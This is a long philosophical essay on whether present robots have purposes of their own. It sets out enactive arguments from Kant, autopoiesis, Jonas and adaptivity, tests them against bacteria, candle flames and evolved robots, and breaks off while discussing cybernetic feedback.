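# Do Present Robots Have Purposes of Their Own? Self-Production, Natural Purposes and the Case Against Robot Autonomy

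## The claim and the standard it applies

When a robot vacuum cleaner's battery runs low, it drives back to its dock, recharges, and goes out again. People naturally say that it returns in order to recharge, and recharges in order to finish the floor. Some philosophers, biologists and roboticists hold that these goals belong entirely to the people who designed and bought the machine. On their view, present robots have no goals of their own, do not act as agents in their own right, and find nothing meaningful, because they do not produce and maintain themselves as organisms do. They would say the same of a robot that outdid every animal at every task, if it did not produce and maintain itself.

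A system's purpose is *intrinsic* if the goal belongs to the system itself, and *extrinsic* if a designer, user or observer gives it the goal. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) makes the fullest argument that robots have only extrinsic purposes. Froese and Ziemke worked within the enactive approach, a school in cognitive science that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch began in 1991 and that grounds mind in the self-maintaining activity of living bodies. They granted that robots which act through sensors and motors had become more robust and flexible than earlier symbol-processing programs. But they objected that an observer can describe almost any such machine as pursuing a goal, and that this description does not show whether the machine has the goal.

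One of Froese and Ziemke's examples is a robot that recharges at a wall socket. If it never reaches the socket, it stands still until someone charges it, and then it carries on. Running out of energy is a failure by the owner's standard, but on their analysis the robot has no standard of its own by which it has failed.

### Kant's tree and Kant's watch

The idea behind this analysis goes back to sections 64 and 65 of Immanuel Kant's *The Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant begins with a man who finds a regular hexagon in the sand of a seemingly uninhabited country. The man will attribute the shape to somebody who had the concept of a hexagon and drew one, rather than to the wind, the sea or passing animals. The hexagon has a purpose behind it, but that purpose was in the mind of whoever drew it. Kant calls such a thing a product of art, and a vacuum cleaner is a product of art in the same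 sense.

Organisms puzzled Kant because they too look as though only a purpose could explain them, yet nature produces them. He called such a thing a *natural purpose* and provisionally defined it as "both cause and effect of itself". His example is a tree, which fits this definition in three ways. First, a tree generates other trees of the same kind, so the kind keeps producing itself. Second, an individual tree produces itself by growing. Kant insists that this differs from a mere increase in size, because the tree first turns raw matter into a material that nothing outside the tree could supply, and then builds itself from that material. Third, the parts of a tree sustain one another. The tree produces its leaves, but the leaves also keep the tree alive, and it dies if they are repeatedly stripped off.

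Section 65 states two conditions based on the example. The first is that the parts can exist and have their form only through their relation to the whole. The second is that the parts make up a whole by being both cause and effect of one another's form.

Artefacts meet the first condition but fail the second. A gear with a particular number of teeth makes no sense apart from the watch it fits, and it has that shape because a watchmaker first had an idea of the whole watch. But one wheel in a watch moves another without producing it. In a more recent translation, *Critique of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, the wheel is "present for the sake of the other but not because of it". Kant adds that a watch does not make other watches, replace parts that someone has removed, or repair itself when it goes wrong. A person outside the watch produced its wheels. Kant concludes that a machine has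 only moving power, while an organism has formative power, which it imparts to the matter it takes in.

Like the parts of the watch, the vacuum cleaner's brush, battery and charging contacts exist for the sake of one another and of the whole machine, but they do not produce one another. Taylor (2020) concludes in *What am I for?* that robots lack purposes of their own without the kind of architecture Kant described. He finds it surprising that the question has stayed at the edge of research on AI and artificial life, given how much philosophers have written about it.

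Later writers changed Kant's position in two ways. Kant thought that no artefact could ever meet the second condition. Froese and Ziemke write that "generally" only living beings meet it, which leaves open the possibility that an engineer might someday build an artefact that meets it too. Kant also held that the concept of a natural purpose only guides our study of organisms and gives us no knowledge of how nature produces them. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, believe modern biology can lift this restriction.

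### Self-production

Their confidence rests largely on a theory that Varela developed in the 1970s with Humberto Maturana, a fellow Chilean biologist. The two wanted to describe the organisation that all living things share, and they coined the word *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for it. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and these components continually regenerate the network and mark the system off as a distinct unit in the space where they exist.

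A single living cell is the standard example. Its metabolism, a network of chemical reactions, makes the molecules that carry on the reactions and the membrane that surrounds them. The membrane lets some substances through and holds others in. Without it, the reacting molecules would drift away and the reactions would stop. This mutual dependence fits Kant's second condition almost exactly, except that a biochemist can trace the steps. Unlike a vacuum cleaner, whose operation produces a clean floor, a cell produces itself by operating.

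Nothing in the definition excludes machines. The version of 1980, which *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010) reproduces, is in fact a definition of an "autopoietic machine". And Maturana and Varela (1980) held that what the components of a machine consist of is irrelevant, apart from the properties that figure in their interactions. A self-producing system of metal and plastic would therefore count, if anyone could make one. (Froese and Ziemke leave open that matter and energy may impose requirements of their own, in which case the choice of material would turn out to be less free than it looks.)

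Behaviour and ancestry do not matter either. As Froese and Ziemke point out, one applies the definition by examining how a thing is organised now, unlike theories based on a system's function or evolutionary history. Behaving exactly like a dog would therefore not help a robot meet the definition, and a cell could meet it even if chemists had made it in a laboratory.

In the strict sense, autopoiesis concerns molecules and a physical boundary. By the late 1970s Varela was complaining that colleagues who applied the word to such things as social institutions were confusing autopoiesis with autonomy. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, Varela (1979) therefore set out a wider notion, *organisational closure*, which is not limited to chemistry. A system is organisationally closed if its processes form a network in which each depends on others to exist, and if together they make up a unit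 that an observer can recognise in whatever domain they occur. Many-celled organisms qualify, and Varela also counted the nervous system, the immune system and even some social systems. An organisationally closed system can still exchange matter with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in food and gives out waste.

In an organisationally closed system, the processes depend on one another for their existence, which feedback alone does not require. The vacuum cleaner has feedback because a falling voltage triggers the drive to the dock, and docking raises the voltage. But no stage of that loop produces the battery, the voltage sensor or the wheels, and all of them would exist if the loop never ran. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) trace the confusion between closure and feedback to the early cyberneticists, the mid-century students of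 control in animals and machines, who equated circular causation with feedback. They also list seven related notions of closure that theorists have proposed, so anyone who uses the word should say what closes on what. In their own account, the circle must run through the efficient causes, meaning whatever does the making.

### Existing by acting

A thing that consists in its own continual production stops existing when that production stops. The philosopher Hans Jonas made this the centre of his account of life. He observed that a feedback machine exists whether it is running or at rest, whereas for an organism "to be going is its very existence" (quoted by Froese and Ziemke). An organism continually replaces the matter in its body, so it is not tied to any particular matter, but it cannot exist without this replacement. Jonas called this relation *needful freedom*.

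Froese and Ziemke describe a robot's way of existing as "being by being" and an organism's as "being by doing". A robot vacuum cleaner is still the same vacuum cleaner after a year under a sofa with a dead battery, but an organism that stopped its own activity for that long would have fallen apart. This dependence on continued activity is called *precariousness*.

Jonas then argued from precariousness to concern. Something that must keep acting in order to exist has its own continuation at stake, so events can be good or bad for it. The case against robots depends mostly on this step. Froese and Ziemke concede that precarious existence does not logically entail a meaningful perspective on the world, and they ask readers to judge the claim by the coherence of the theory it makes possible. Jonas also overstated the contrast between running and resting, since a bacterial spore can lie dormant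 for years with almost no metabolism and then revive.

### Two kinds of autonomy

Many roboticists would consider all this beside the point, because they already call their machines autonomous, meaning that the machines can act without step-by-step human control. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, called this *behavioural autonomy* and distinguished it from *constitutive autonomy*, which a system has if it generates and sustains its own identity under conditions that tend to destroy it. Constitutive autonomy is, in effect, organisational closure together with precariousness.

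Much of the misunderstanding about robot autonomy comes from using the word in these two senses. Robots and animals differ in their degree of behavioural autonomy, and the gap narrows as robots improve. The vacuum cleaner already has a fair amount, since it finds its own way round the furniture. But an animal also has constitutive autonomy, which a robot lacks however well it performs. Froese and Ziemke add that constitutive autonomy entails behavioural autonomy, because a system that has to maintain its identity has a point of reference for interacting with the world. A system can have behavioural autonomy without constitutive autonomy.

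### The argument

Stripped of its setting, Froese and Ziemke's argument runs as follows.

1. A system has intrinsic purposes only if it is constitutively autonomous.
2. A system engages in *sense-making* (it deals with its surroundings as good or bad for its own continued existence) only if it is constitutively autonomous and also has *adaptivity* (it can detect a drift towards the limits of its own viability and act to reverse it).
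3. Present robots are not constitutively autonomous.
4. So present robots have no intrinsic purposes and do not engage in sense-making.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

Premises 1 and 2 are conceptual claims about what it takes to have a goal or to find something meaningful, so no measurement on a robot could refute them. Most of the support for premise 1 comes from Kant and Jonas. Premise 2 adds adaptivity because constitutive autonomy alone yields only an all-or-nothing norm, under which all events that do not destroy the system are equally good.

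Premise 2 also implies that self-regulation without constitutive autonomy is not enough, and Froese and Ziemke argue for this separately. They criticize a definition by the theorists Bourgine and Stewart, under which a system is cognitive if it uses what it senses to trigger actions that satisfy some "viability constraint". Bourgine and Stewart's example is a robot on a table that must neither stand still nor fall off the edge. Froese and Ziemke add a rule that the robot must also stay on one side of the table. The robot now counts as cognitive for as long as it happens to stay there and stops being cognitive when it crosses the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot and matters only to the experimenter who made up the rule.

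The example works well for arbitrary rules but less well for the rule about the edge, because a fall could smash the robot whatever the experimenter had chosen. Froese and Ziemke do not discuss this problem, but they could reply that only the experimenter's other rule stops the robot from avoiding the edge forever by standing still, whereas an organism that did the same would die.

Premise 3 is empirical. We can check it by looking at what robots are and where their parts come from, and because it concerns present robots, engineers could make it false. Rubin and colleagues upheld the same premise in August 2026 for large language models and the agents that run on them. The premise is hard to check, though, because Froese and Ziemke ask only that a system generate its own identity "at some level of description", and they admit that outside chemistry nobody yet knows how to tell whether a system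 does. A membrane is at least a helpful sign in molecular systems, but there is no comparable sign for patterns of behaviour. Denying that any robot generates its own identity at any level of description therefore claims more than their methods can establish, even if the denial is plainly right about the hardware.

Froese and Ziemke treat constitutive autonomy and adaptivity as necessary conditions for agency. They expressly decline to call them sufficient, and they expect later work to add further conditions. Their argument can therefore be used to show that a machine is not an agent, but meeting both conditions would not prove that a machine is one. They are less careful about purposes. In a summary table, they state that constitutive autonomy *entails* intrinsic teleology, their term for having intrinsic purposes, which would make constitutive autonomy sufficient for purposes by itself.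 The discrepancy makes no difference for a vacuum cleaner, which lacks constitutive autonomy, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to build an artificial cell, which might have it.

### Type I and Type II

Froese and Ziemke use the two requirements to classify the systems that AI researchers build. A Type I system exists whether or not it does anything, while a Type II system exists only through its own activity. Within each type, a letter from a to c indicates how the system interacts with its surroundings.

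| Grade | Interaction with the surroundings | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Minimal | Expert systems, which answer queries from stored rules | A mathematical model of a cell-like membrane that mends its own holes |
| b | Senses and moves, each affecting the other | Most mobile robots, from Grey Walter's mechanical "tortoises" onwards | A simulated cell that drifts towards its food |
| c | Also regulates its sensing and moving against a limit on its viability | Simulated robots that readjust after a disturbance to their sensors | None as of 2009 |

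The vacuum cleaner belongs in Type Ib, though one could argue for Ic because it changes what it does when its charge runs down. The manufacturer set that limit, and in Type I the limit always comes from outside the machine. Better sensors and more learning can move a machine down the Type I column but never across to the other column.

Froese and Ziemke call the crossing the "hard problem" of enactive AI. The usual methods don't solve it, because an engineer who assembles an agent part by part fixes its identity from outside, and an evolutionary algorithm needs existing individuals to select among. The remaining option is to set up conditions under which an agent forms itself, and they do not claim to know how to do this. The Type II entries in the table are all models, and enactive theorists disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system can itself be self-producing.

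### Four questions to put to a system

A vacuum cleaner fails every requirement of the standard, so it is a useful illustration but doesn't show how to judge systems that meet only some of them. A robot might, for example, meet one requirement by replacing its own parts but fail another because it still exists when switched off. It therefore helps to break the standard into questions that can have different answers.

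1. What makes and replaces its parts? This is what Kant's second condition and the definition of autopoiesis both turn on. A factory makes the parts of a vacuum cleaner, and its owner or a repair shop replaces them.
2. Does it still exist as the same thing when it stops? Jonas's contrast between machine and organism depends on the answer. The vacuum cleaner does, for as long as its plastic lasts.
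3. Where does its standard of success come from? For the vacuum cleaner it comes from the engineers who decided what counts as a finished floor, and from the household that wanted one.
4. Does it regulate itself against limits set by its own organisation? The vacuum cleaner does regulate itself, by heading for the dock when its charge falls below a threshold. But an engineer chose the threshold so that the machine would not strand itself in the middle of a job, and if the charge falls to zero the only thing that ends is the cleaning.

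## A swimming bacterium and a candle flame: does self-production create purposes?

If self-production gives anything a purpose, it should give one to a bacterium. A bacterium makes its own enzymes and membrane, decays if its metabolism stops for long, and has a minimum energy requirement set by its own chemistry. In all these respects it is the opposite of the robot vacuum cleaner. It is less obvious that a bacterium has its own standard of success, because biologists may be supplying that standard when they describe it as searching for food.

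The answer matters for robots because Froese and Ziemke make constitutive autonomy a requirement for having purposes. If a bacterium's purposes don't come from self-production, it is hard to see why a robot should need self-production to have purposes.

### How sugar becomes food

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can move towards sugar even though it cannot steer. It swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and sets off again in a random direction. While it swims, receptors in its membrane detect sugar, and a chain of reactions inside the cell compares the present amount with the amount a few seconds ago. If the amount is rising, the reactions make the next tumble less likely, so the cell keeps going. Otherwise it tumbles at its usual rate. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts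 towards higher concentrations. There it takes in sugar and breaks it down for energy and building material, some of which goes into new receptors, motors and membrane.

Varela used this example, with sucrose as the sugar, in a 1991 essay that Weber and Varela quote. We can learn from chemistry that sucrose forms gradients and can cross a cell membrane, but it is food only for an organism whose metabolism uses it. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* cannot break sucrose down, so sucrose in the same dish may be food for one bacterium and useless to its neighbour. Varela concluded that an organism's world contains more significance than its physical environment does.

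Weber and Varela generalize from such cases. A cell exists only because its own activity keeps producing it. Some events in its surroundings help that activity to continue, others threaten it, and most make no difference. The events that help or threaten it therefore have a value relative to the cell, which the cell shows by approaching or escaping. So the cell has a point of view, from which sugar is good and poison is bad. Weber and Varela find two purposes here. The basic one is to maintain the cell's own identity, and the other, which follows from it, is to give meaning to the cell's surroundings.

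Most of this is uncontroversial. "Food" is a relational word, like "fuel" or "antidote", and the relation between sucrose and a metabolism is a plain fact. The difficult step is from "this helps the cell to continue" to "this is good from the cell's point of view". Weber and Varela hold that an individual which produces itself is "ipso facto a locus of sensation and agency". *Ipso facto* means "by that very fact", so there is no intermediate step to examine. They grant that one can look at the circle of metabolism and membrane entirely from the outside, as most biochemists do, but insist that a point of view comes into existence at the same time. The biochemist's description does not include that point of view.

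The biochemist Julius Adler found in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some substances it cannot metabolise, and that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swim towards it. The receptors respond to the molecule whether or not it benefits the cell. This counts against any view on which the swimming itself shows what is good for the cell. But it also helps Weber and Varela, because a standard must be something the cell can fall short of. A bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical does seem to have gone wrong, and if it has, the standard must lie in its metabolism.

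### Better and worse

Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactive theorist, shared Weber and Varela's aim but thought that self-production alone could not achieve it. In *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* (2005), he objected that self-production is all or nothing. A cell with a minute's reserves produces itself just as fully as a cell with a week's reserves. By the definition of autopoiesis alone, therefore, sugary water is no better for a cell than plain water as long as the cell is surviving in both.

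Di Paolo also disliked Weber and Varela's vocabulary of purpose. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, reports that Di Paolo took their claims about purpose as a provisional statement of what science has to explain. On this account, the explanation should start from purely descriptive terms and arrive at concepts such as sense-making only at the end.

His proposal was adaptivity. A system is adaptive if, in some circumstances, it regulates its states and its relation to its surroundings so that two things happen when those states come close enough to a viability limit:

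1. The system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the limit from tendencies that lead away from it, and responds to them differently.
2. Its response turns tendencies of the dangerous kind into tendencies of the safe kind, or at least shifts them that way, so that the system does not cross the limit.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a bacterium has a store of 100 units of energy and falls apart if the store drops below 20. At rest it uses 2 units a minute, and there is no food where it is, so it has 40 minutes. After 25 minutes the store is down to 50 and still falling, which makes the cell start swimming. Swimming uses 2.5 units a minute, so the 30 units above the limit will last 12 minutes instead of 15. Six minutes later, with 35 units left, the cell reaches sugary water and starts taking in 4.5 units a minute. Its store now grows by 2 units a minute and passes 50 again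 seven and a half minutes later.

The cell meets the first condition if it swims off when its store is at 50 and falling, but stays and feeds when its store is at 50 and rising. It meets the second because its response turned a loss of 2 units a minute into a gain of 2. Changing the example slightly shows that adaptivity is not the same as survival.

| Bacterium | Outcome | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|
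| Swims off when its store falls to 50; food is 6 minutes away | Reaches food with 35 units left | Yes |
| Never responds, but a current carries it to the food | Survives | No |
| Never responds, but starts with 1,000 units | Lasts 490 minutes, then dies | No |
| Swims off when its store falls to 50; food is 15 minutes away | Dies after swimming for 12 minutes | Yes |

The bacterium with the enormous store is robust because it can survive a long famine, but while alive it does not distinguish famine from plenty. The unlucky swimmer counts as adaptive because Di Paolo requires only a capacity that works in some circumstances.

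Adaptivity turns bare self-production into sense-making. An adaptive cell responds differently to better and worse conditions while it can still survive both, and a biologist can confirm this by experiment without using words like "purpose" or "concern". This improves on Weber and Varela's inference. But the experiment would give the same numbers for a machine with a battery, a voltmeter and a charging station. Enactive theorists therefore apply the definition only to systems that already produce themselves, whose limits come from their own organisation. The argument still depends on whether self-production makes the limit of 20 units matter to the cell, or only makes it the point at which the chemistry fails.

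### The candle flame

Maturana and Varela originally thought that self-production does not create purposes. In the passages García-Valdecasas quotes from their 1980 book, they describe living systems as machines without purposes. They hold that purposes belong to an observer's description of a machine, not to its organisation. Varela had changed his mind by the end of the century, and his article with Weber appeared after his death.

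The definition of autopoiesis stayed essentially the same when Varela changed his mind about purposes, and he had not discovered a new property of cells. He had started to read the definition together with Jonas's philosophy of life. This is fairly good evidence that purposes do not follow from the definition alone, since one of the two people who invented it had spent years denying that they did.

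Maturana kept to the older view, and Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, used it against the enactive approach. They targeted Evan Thompson's account of the swimming bacterium, which relies on two features. The first is a closed loop in which the bacterium's sensing and movement depend on each other. The second is selectivity, because its body connects it with only some parts of the world, such as sugar.

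They argue against the loop by comparing an arrow with a circle. An arrow has a beginning, an end and a direction, and a circle has none of these. We can say that the bacterium senses sugar and then swims, but we could just as well start with the swimming. The water is another link in the circle, and nothing about the circle marks the water as what the other links are directed at. Maturana even said that a living system, operating as a closed system, has no inside or outside.

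Villalobos and Ward use a candle flame to argue that selectivity alone does not bring in purpose. Oxygen keeps the flame alight, while argon and nitrogen play no part in the burning. The flame and the mixture of gases around it change each other. The flame can keep burning only in contact with the right gases, yet nobody concludes that it seeks oxygen or finds it valuable. They allow that selectivity and a closed loop might together be enough for purpose, but reply that since neither is enough by itself, somebody should explain why the combination is.

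This claim is narrower than saying that a cell has no more purpose than a flame. Villalobos and Ward leave open whether something else might justify talk of purpose in living things, and they set adaptivity aside without discussing it.

The argument from the circle is the weaker of their two arguments. It concerns the loop of sensing and moving, which runs through the water and so includes the sugar. But Weber and Varela began with the loop of production, where the difference between inside and outside doesn't depend on an observer, because the cell makes its enzymes and membrane but not the sugar.

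The flame is much harder to dismiss, because it also helps to produce itself. Its heat melts the wax and turns it to vapour, and the burning vapour gives off the heat. The hot gas rises and pulls in fresh air from below. Jonas contrasts things that can rest with things that exist only by acting. A flame that stops burning is no longer a flame, so by this contrast it belongs with the organisms. This kind of precariousness therefore can't be enough for concern by itself.

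Adaptivity does separate the bacterium from the flame. A flame under a glass jar dims as the oxygen runs low, but the dimming is only an effect of the shortage. It brings in no more oxygen, and the flame goes out. The bacterium responds to a shortage by moving to places where it can get what it lacks. An enactive theorist can therefore accept everything in the candle example and say that the flame lacks adaptivity, which is one of the conditions for sense-making. But Di Paolo's adaptivity was supposed to add degrees of better and worse to a purpose that self-production had already supplied, and the flame casts doubt on whether self-production supplies a purpose at all.

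### Autocatalysis

García-Valdecasas makes a similar objection using an example from chemistry. In autocatalysis, the products of a set of reactions speed up the reactions that make them. In a simple case, molecule A helps make molecule B, and B helps make A. With a supply of raw materials, the pair keeps producing itself. García-Valdecasas argues that such processes have the defining features of autopoiesis, although they are not alive and have no purposes.

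Whether the chemicals meet these conditions depends on how strictly one takes the requirement that the network mark itself off as a unit. Two chemicals in a beaker do not do this, because the beaker holds them together and their reactions did not produce it. If the reactions also produced a film that enclosed them, they would fit the definition much better. But they would then look much like a primitive cell, and it would be less obvious that they had no purposes. The objection is therefore strongest against Varela's wider notion of organisational closure, which does not require a physical boundary.

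García-Valdecasas holds that organisms really have purposes, but that theories of self-production locate them in the wrong place. In his view, a system with purposes of its own must be an individual, be able to act on its own behalf, and have a beneficiary of its work. Ordinary self-organising processes don't meet these conditions because they use up the differences in energy and material that sustain them, as a flame consumes its candle. He favours teleodynamics, a theory in which several such processes constrain one another.

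The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who developed the theory, illustrates it with an imaginary molecular system. A set of autocatalytic reactions produces a by-product that assembles into a shell. The shell encloses the catalysts and stops the reactions before they use up the materials around them. If something breaks the shell, the reactions start again and build another.

Deacon's system would persist while sitting idle between one breakage and the next. If it is the simplest thing with an end of its own, then having purposes does not require constant activity, and a robot's ability to survive being switched off would be weaker evidence against its having purposes than Jonas's followers suppose. The robot would still fail to qualify because it cannot rebuild what has broken.

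### What a cell has that a flame lacks

Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich gave a more direct answer to the flame example in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2017). They used the notion of *closure of constraints*, which Mossio had developed with Maël Montévil. A constraint channels a process without being changed by it, at least while the process lasts. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up, because the reaction leaves it unchanged. Over a longer time the enzyme wears out and has to be replaced by another process, which needs constraints too. A system has closure of constraints if each of its constraints depends on others in the set for its production or repair, and contributes to the production or repair of others in turn.

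A cell has many such dependences besides the one between its metabolism and its membrane. Ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, make its enzymes and the proteins that go into new ribosomes. They also make the membrane pumps that bring in material for all of this.

In a candle, the wick channels melted wax to the flame, and the rim of solid wax keeps the pool from spilling. The flame makes neither and eventually destroys both. A modern wick trims itself because the candle maker plaited its threads, which makes it curl into the hot edge of the flame and burn off. The flame sustains its own heat and draught, which is a modest kind of self-maintenance, but it has no distinct structures that build and repair one another.

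In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) draw on Mossio and Bich to make the same point about stability in general. A flame, a hurricane and a cell can all persist or return to a typical state, but the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. They argue that if we called everything with a preferred state an agent, we could no longer tell a norm that a system generates from one that a user or an observer brings to it.

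Closure of constraints also partly provides the explanation that Villalobos and Ward ask for. A part can malfunction when a system has distinct parts that depend on one another, as a bacterium does and a flame does not. A leaking pump does a poor job of something the ribosomes and the membrane need, and we can say so without referring to what anyone wants.

It is less clear that this gives the cell as a whole a purpose. In the version that Mossio developed with Alvaro Moreno, as García-Valdecasas describes it, a self-maintaining system is teleological because its activity helps to explain why it exists. But a candle flame's activity also helps to explain why the flame still exists, since it keeps melting wax. The theory therefore needs closure of constraints to exclude the flame, and closure provides a principled way to do this only for the functions of parts. García-Valdecasas objects that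 these theories never identify an ultimate beneficiary. The pump works for the cell, but it remains unclear why the cell's continued existence should count as a good rather than as something that happens.

A defender can reply that there is nothing further to identify, because an intrinsic purpose is simply an effect by which a closed organisation keeps itself going. This is a respectable position, and it makes the purposes of bacteria as real as their pumps. But a purpose in this thin sense falls well short of the concern that Jonas had in mind. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish systems that are autonomous, because they regenerate their own constraints, from systems that are goal-directed, because they tend to maintain the conditions of their viability. They call a system an agent only if it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. They also deny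 that an internally grounded end alone is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

### The observer's contribution

All of these replies assume that organisms really have purposes. Kant held that we only judge organisms as if a purpose had produced them.

Many modern biologists take "as if" to mean that the language of purpose is a convenient shorthand, which a causal explanation could replace at any time. Weber and Varela point out that Kant's own view was stronger. He thought that minds like ours could never understand organisms without the idea of purpose, and that no Newton would ever explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone. He also held that we must subordinate mechanical explanation of organisms to explanation by purposes, which some of his readers have taken as a hint that purposes belong to the organisms themselves.

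If Weber and Varela are right, the theory of self-production provides the explanation of organisms that Kant thought impossible. It traces the causes and effects by which a network of reactions produces the components that sustain it. This would remove Kant's reason for thinking that we cannot explain organisms, but it wouldn't show that what we have explained is a purpose. Someone who regards purpose as shorthand for causes and effects could welcome the theory as the full account of them. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* is more favourable to Mossio's school and holds that it succeeds in making biological purpose a part of nature. But that success depends on accepting more than one kind of causality, so that mechanism and purpose can belong to a single causal network. Anyone who thinks there is only one kind will see no purpose in the network, however complicated it is.

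The computer scientists Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) raise the same doubt in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, arguing that the meaning of sugar to a bacterium is "in the head of an external observer". Critics of AI say the same about the meaning of a program's behaviour. Botelho and colleagues think a bacterium follows rules just as a program does, because its inner state and the natural forces acting on it determine what it does next. They add that no organism makes everything about itself from within, since it did not make the electrical and gravitational forces that govern its parts. If a bacterium's metabolism does not give it meanings, then having a metabolism cannot be a requirement for meaning.

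The remark about forces doesn't count against self-production, because nobody who defends it claims that cells make the laws of physics. Nor can following rules be what deprives the bacterium of meanings, because Botelho and colleagues think that human behaviour also emerges from rule-following mechanisms, and they have no doubt that things matter to humans. They deny the bacterium meanings because they also require a system to recognise its own goals and see how events bear on them. A bacterium surely fails that test. But Botelho and colleagues acknowledge that Thompson and Froese distinguish the sense-making of simple organisms from the first-person perspective of conscious beings. The two sides are largely talking about different things, and a bacterium could have sense-making without a first-person perspective.

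### The evidence of being alive

If every purpose depended on an observer, the observer's own purposes would be hard to explain. Someone who describes a bacterium as looking for sugar has the purpose of describing it, and doesn't need a second observer to have that purpose. Jonas built on this point by arguing that we know at least one kind of organism from the inside, and find purposes there directly. When we see a bacterium swim away from a harmful chemical, we recognise a simple form of the striving we know in ourselves. Weber and Varela quote him as saying, "Life can only be known by life."

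Weber and Varela rely heavily on this argument. Kant had contrasted our intellect, which has to work with general concepts, with an imaginable one that would grasp organisms directly by intuition, and he denied that human beings could ever have the second kind. Weber and Varela answer that we do have it, because we are living matter. Froese and Ziemke appeal to experience more cautiously. They write that our own experience confirms that we are agents with concerns, and that one could argue that our evolutionary kinship with other living things allows us to attribute something similar to them.

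The appeal to our own experience rebuts the claim that all purposes are ascribed by an observer. But if we use it to argue that self-production creates purposes, we lose one of the attractions of autopoiesis, which was that anybody could apply the definition by examining how a thing is organised. If we need our own experience to know that a self-producing system has a point of view, examining its organisation is no longer enough.

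Human beings are also an awkward example to start from. We are alive and have purposes, but we also have brains, bodies of many cells and a long evolutionary history, and we cannot tell by introspection which of these our purposes depend on. Weber and Varela's own theory adds to the problem, because they say that a many-celled organism is not itself an autopoietic unit in the way a cell is, and that it inherits its autonomy and sense-making through the configuration of its nervous system. On their account, then, the nervous system plays an essential part in the one creature whose purposes we know at first hand, whereas a bacterium has no nervous system.

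Kinship can give us a reason to attribute purposes only to our relatives, and it gives us no reason to deny them to a robot, which isn't related to us. To deny them, we would also need to claim that self-production is the feature that matters, and experience does not show that.

It is therefore important that Froese and Ziemke concede that the step from metabolism to a meaningful perspective is not logically forced. It is reasonable to defend the step by the coherence of the theory it allows, and many good theories have no better defence. But a coherent theory connecting purpose with metabolism does not prove that nothing without a metabolism can have purposes, particularly when a rival theory is also coherent.

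### Purposes from a history of selection

The rival account explains functions by their history. Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed versions of it from the 1970s onwards. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because animals have hearts today as a result of what pumping did for their ancestors. Similarly, the function of *E. coli*'s receptors is to lead it to food, because ancestors with such receptors found more food and left more descendants. This account deals easily with Adler's useless chemicals, because a receptor that leads the cell towards one of them is failing to do what natural selection favoured it for.

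The two theories usually agree about ordinary bacteria, but they disagree about a bacterium with no evolutionary history. Suppose a chance collision of molecules produced an exact duplicate of a living *E. coli*. Its pumps and receptors would have functions at once according to Mossio and Bich's theory, since each would already be helping to maintain the rest of the cell, but would have none according to the selection theory, because nothing had selected them. Many people find it hard to believe that they would have no functions, and this is the usual objection to historical theories. Defenders of these theories reply that a theory of the functions of real organisms need not fit our intuitions about one that formed by such an unlikely accident.

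Some robots are the opposite case, with a suitable past but no self-production. Engineers can evolve a robot's control program by making many variants, keeping those that score best, copying them with small changes, and repeating this for hundreds of generations. Suppose the final program contains a circuit that turns the robot away from walls. The circuit is there because similar circuits kept earlier robots from crashing. If a history of selection is enough to give something a function, this circuit has a function, even though the robot has never made or repaired any part of itself.

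Training is a less clear case because it usually adjusts the connections of a single network instead of choosing among copies. A theory that requires reproduction would exclude it. But the philosopher Justin Garson has argued that selection can take place when some members of a population merely outlast others, as connections between nerve cells do in a developing brain. Under a theory of this kind, the parts of a trained network might have functions too.

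An enactive theorist will answer that the purpose is still the engineer's, because an engineer wrote the scoring rule. Sheepdogs make this answer less convincing, since shepherds bred them for the shepherds' own purposes, yet the urge to herd now belongs to the dog. The enactive theorist can say that the urge is the dog's own because the dog is alive, but then the real objection to the robot is that it is not alive, rather than that an engineer wrote its scoring rule.

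A better answer is that a part can have a function without the whole having a goal. The circuit may be for avoiding walls even if a crash is not bad for the robot. This seems right, so selection alone does not give a robot concerns. But closure of constraints has the same problem with the bacterium. It explains the pump's function but leaves unclear why the cell's survival should be a good. If this problem shows that an evolved robot has no purposes of its own, the enactive theorist has to explain how a bacterium can have them.

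## Thermostats, torpedoes and robots with programmed hunger

People who deny that robots have goals of their own usually argue that somebody else put the goals there, which is a simpler reason than the lack of a metabolism. A thermostat, the plainest case, turns on the heating when the room falls below 20 degrees because someone set the dial to 20. If they set it to 15, it will hold the room at 15 just as steadily, and the difference matters only to the people in the room.

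Even so, the thermostat brings about a particular result and corrects departures from it. In the 1940s three scientists argued that purpose consists in this kind of correction.

### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one. The two men then worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to turn this idea into a general account of behaviour.

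Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. They held that not every machine meets this description. A clock runs in an orderly way but does not move towards any final state. A gun can be used to hit a target, but it fires equally well without one. They called a target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, "intrinsically purposeful". Signals from the target show how far off course the torpedo is, and its steering reduces the error, a process engineers call negative feedback.

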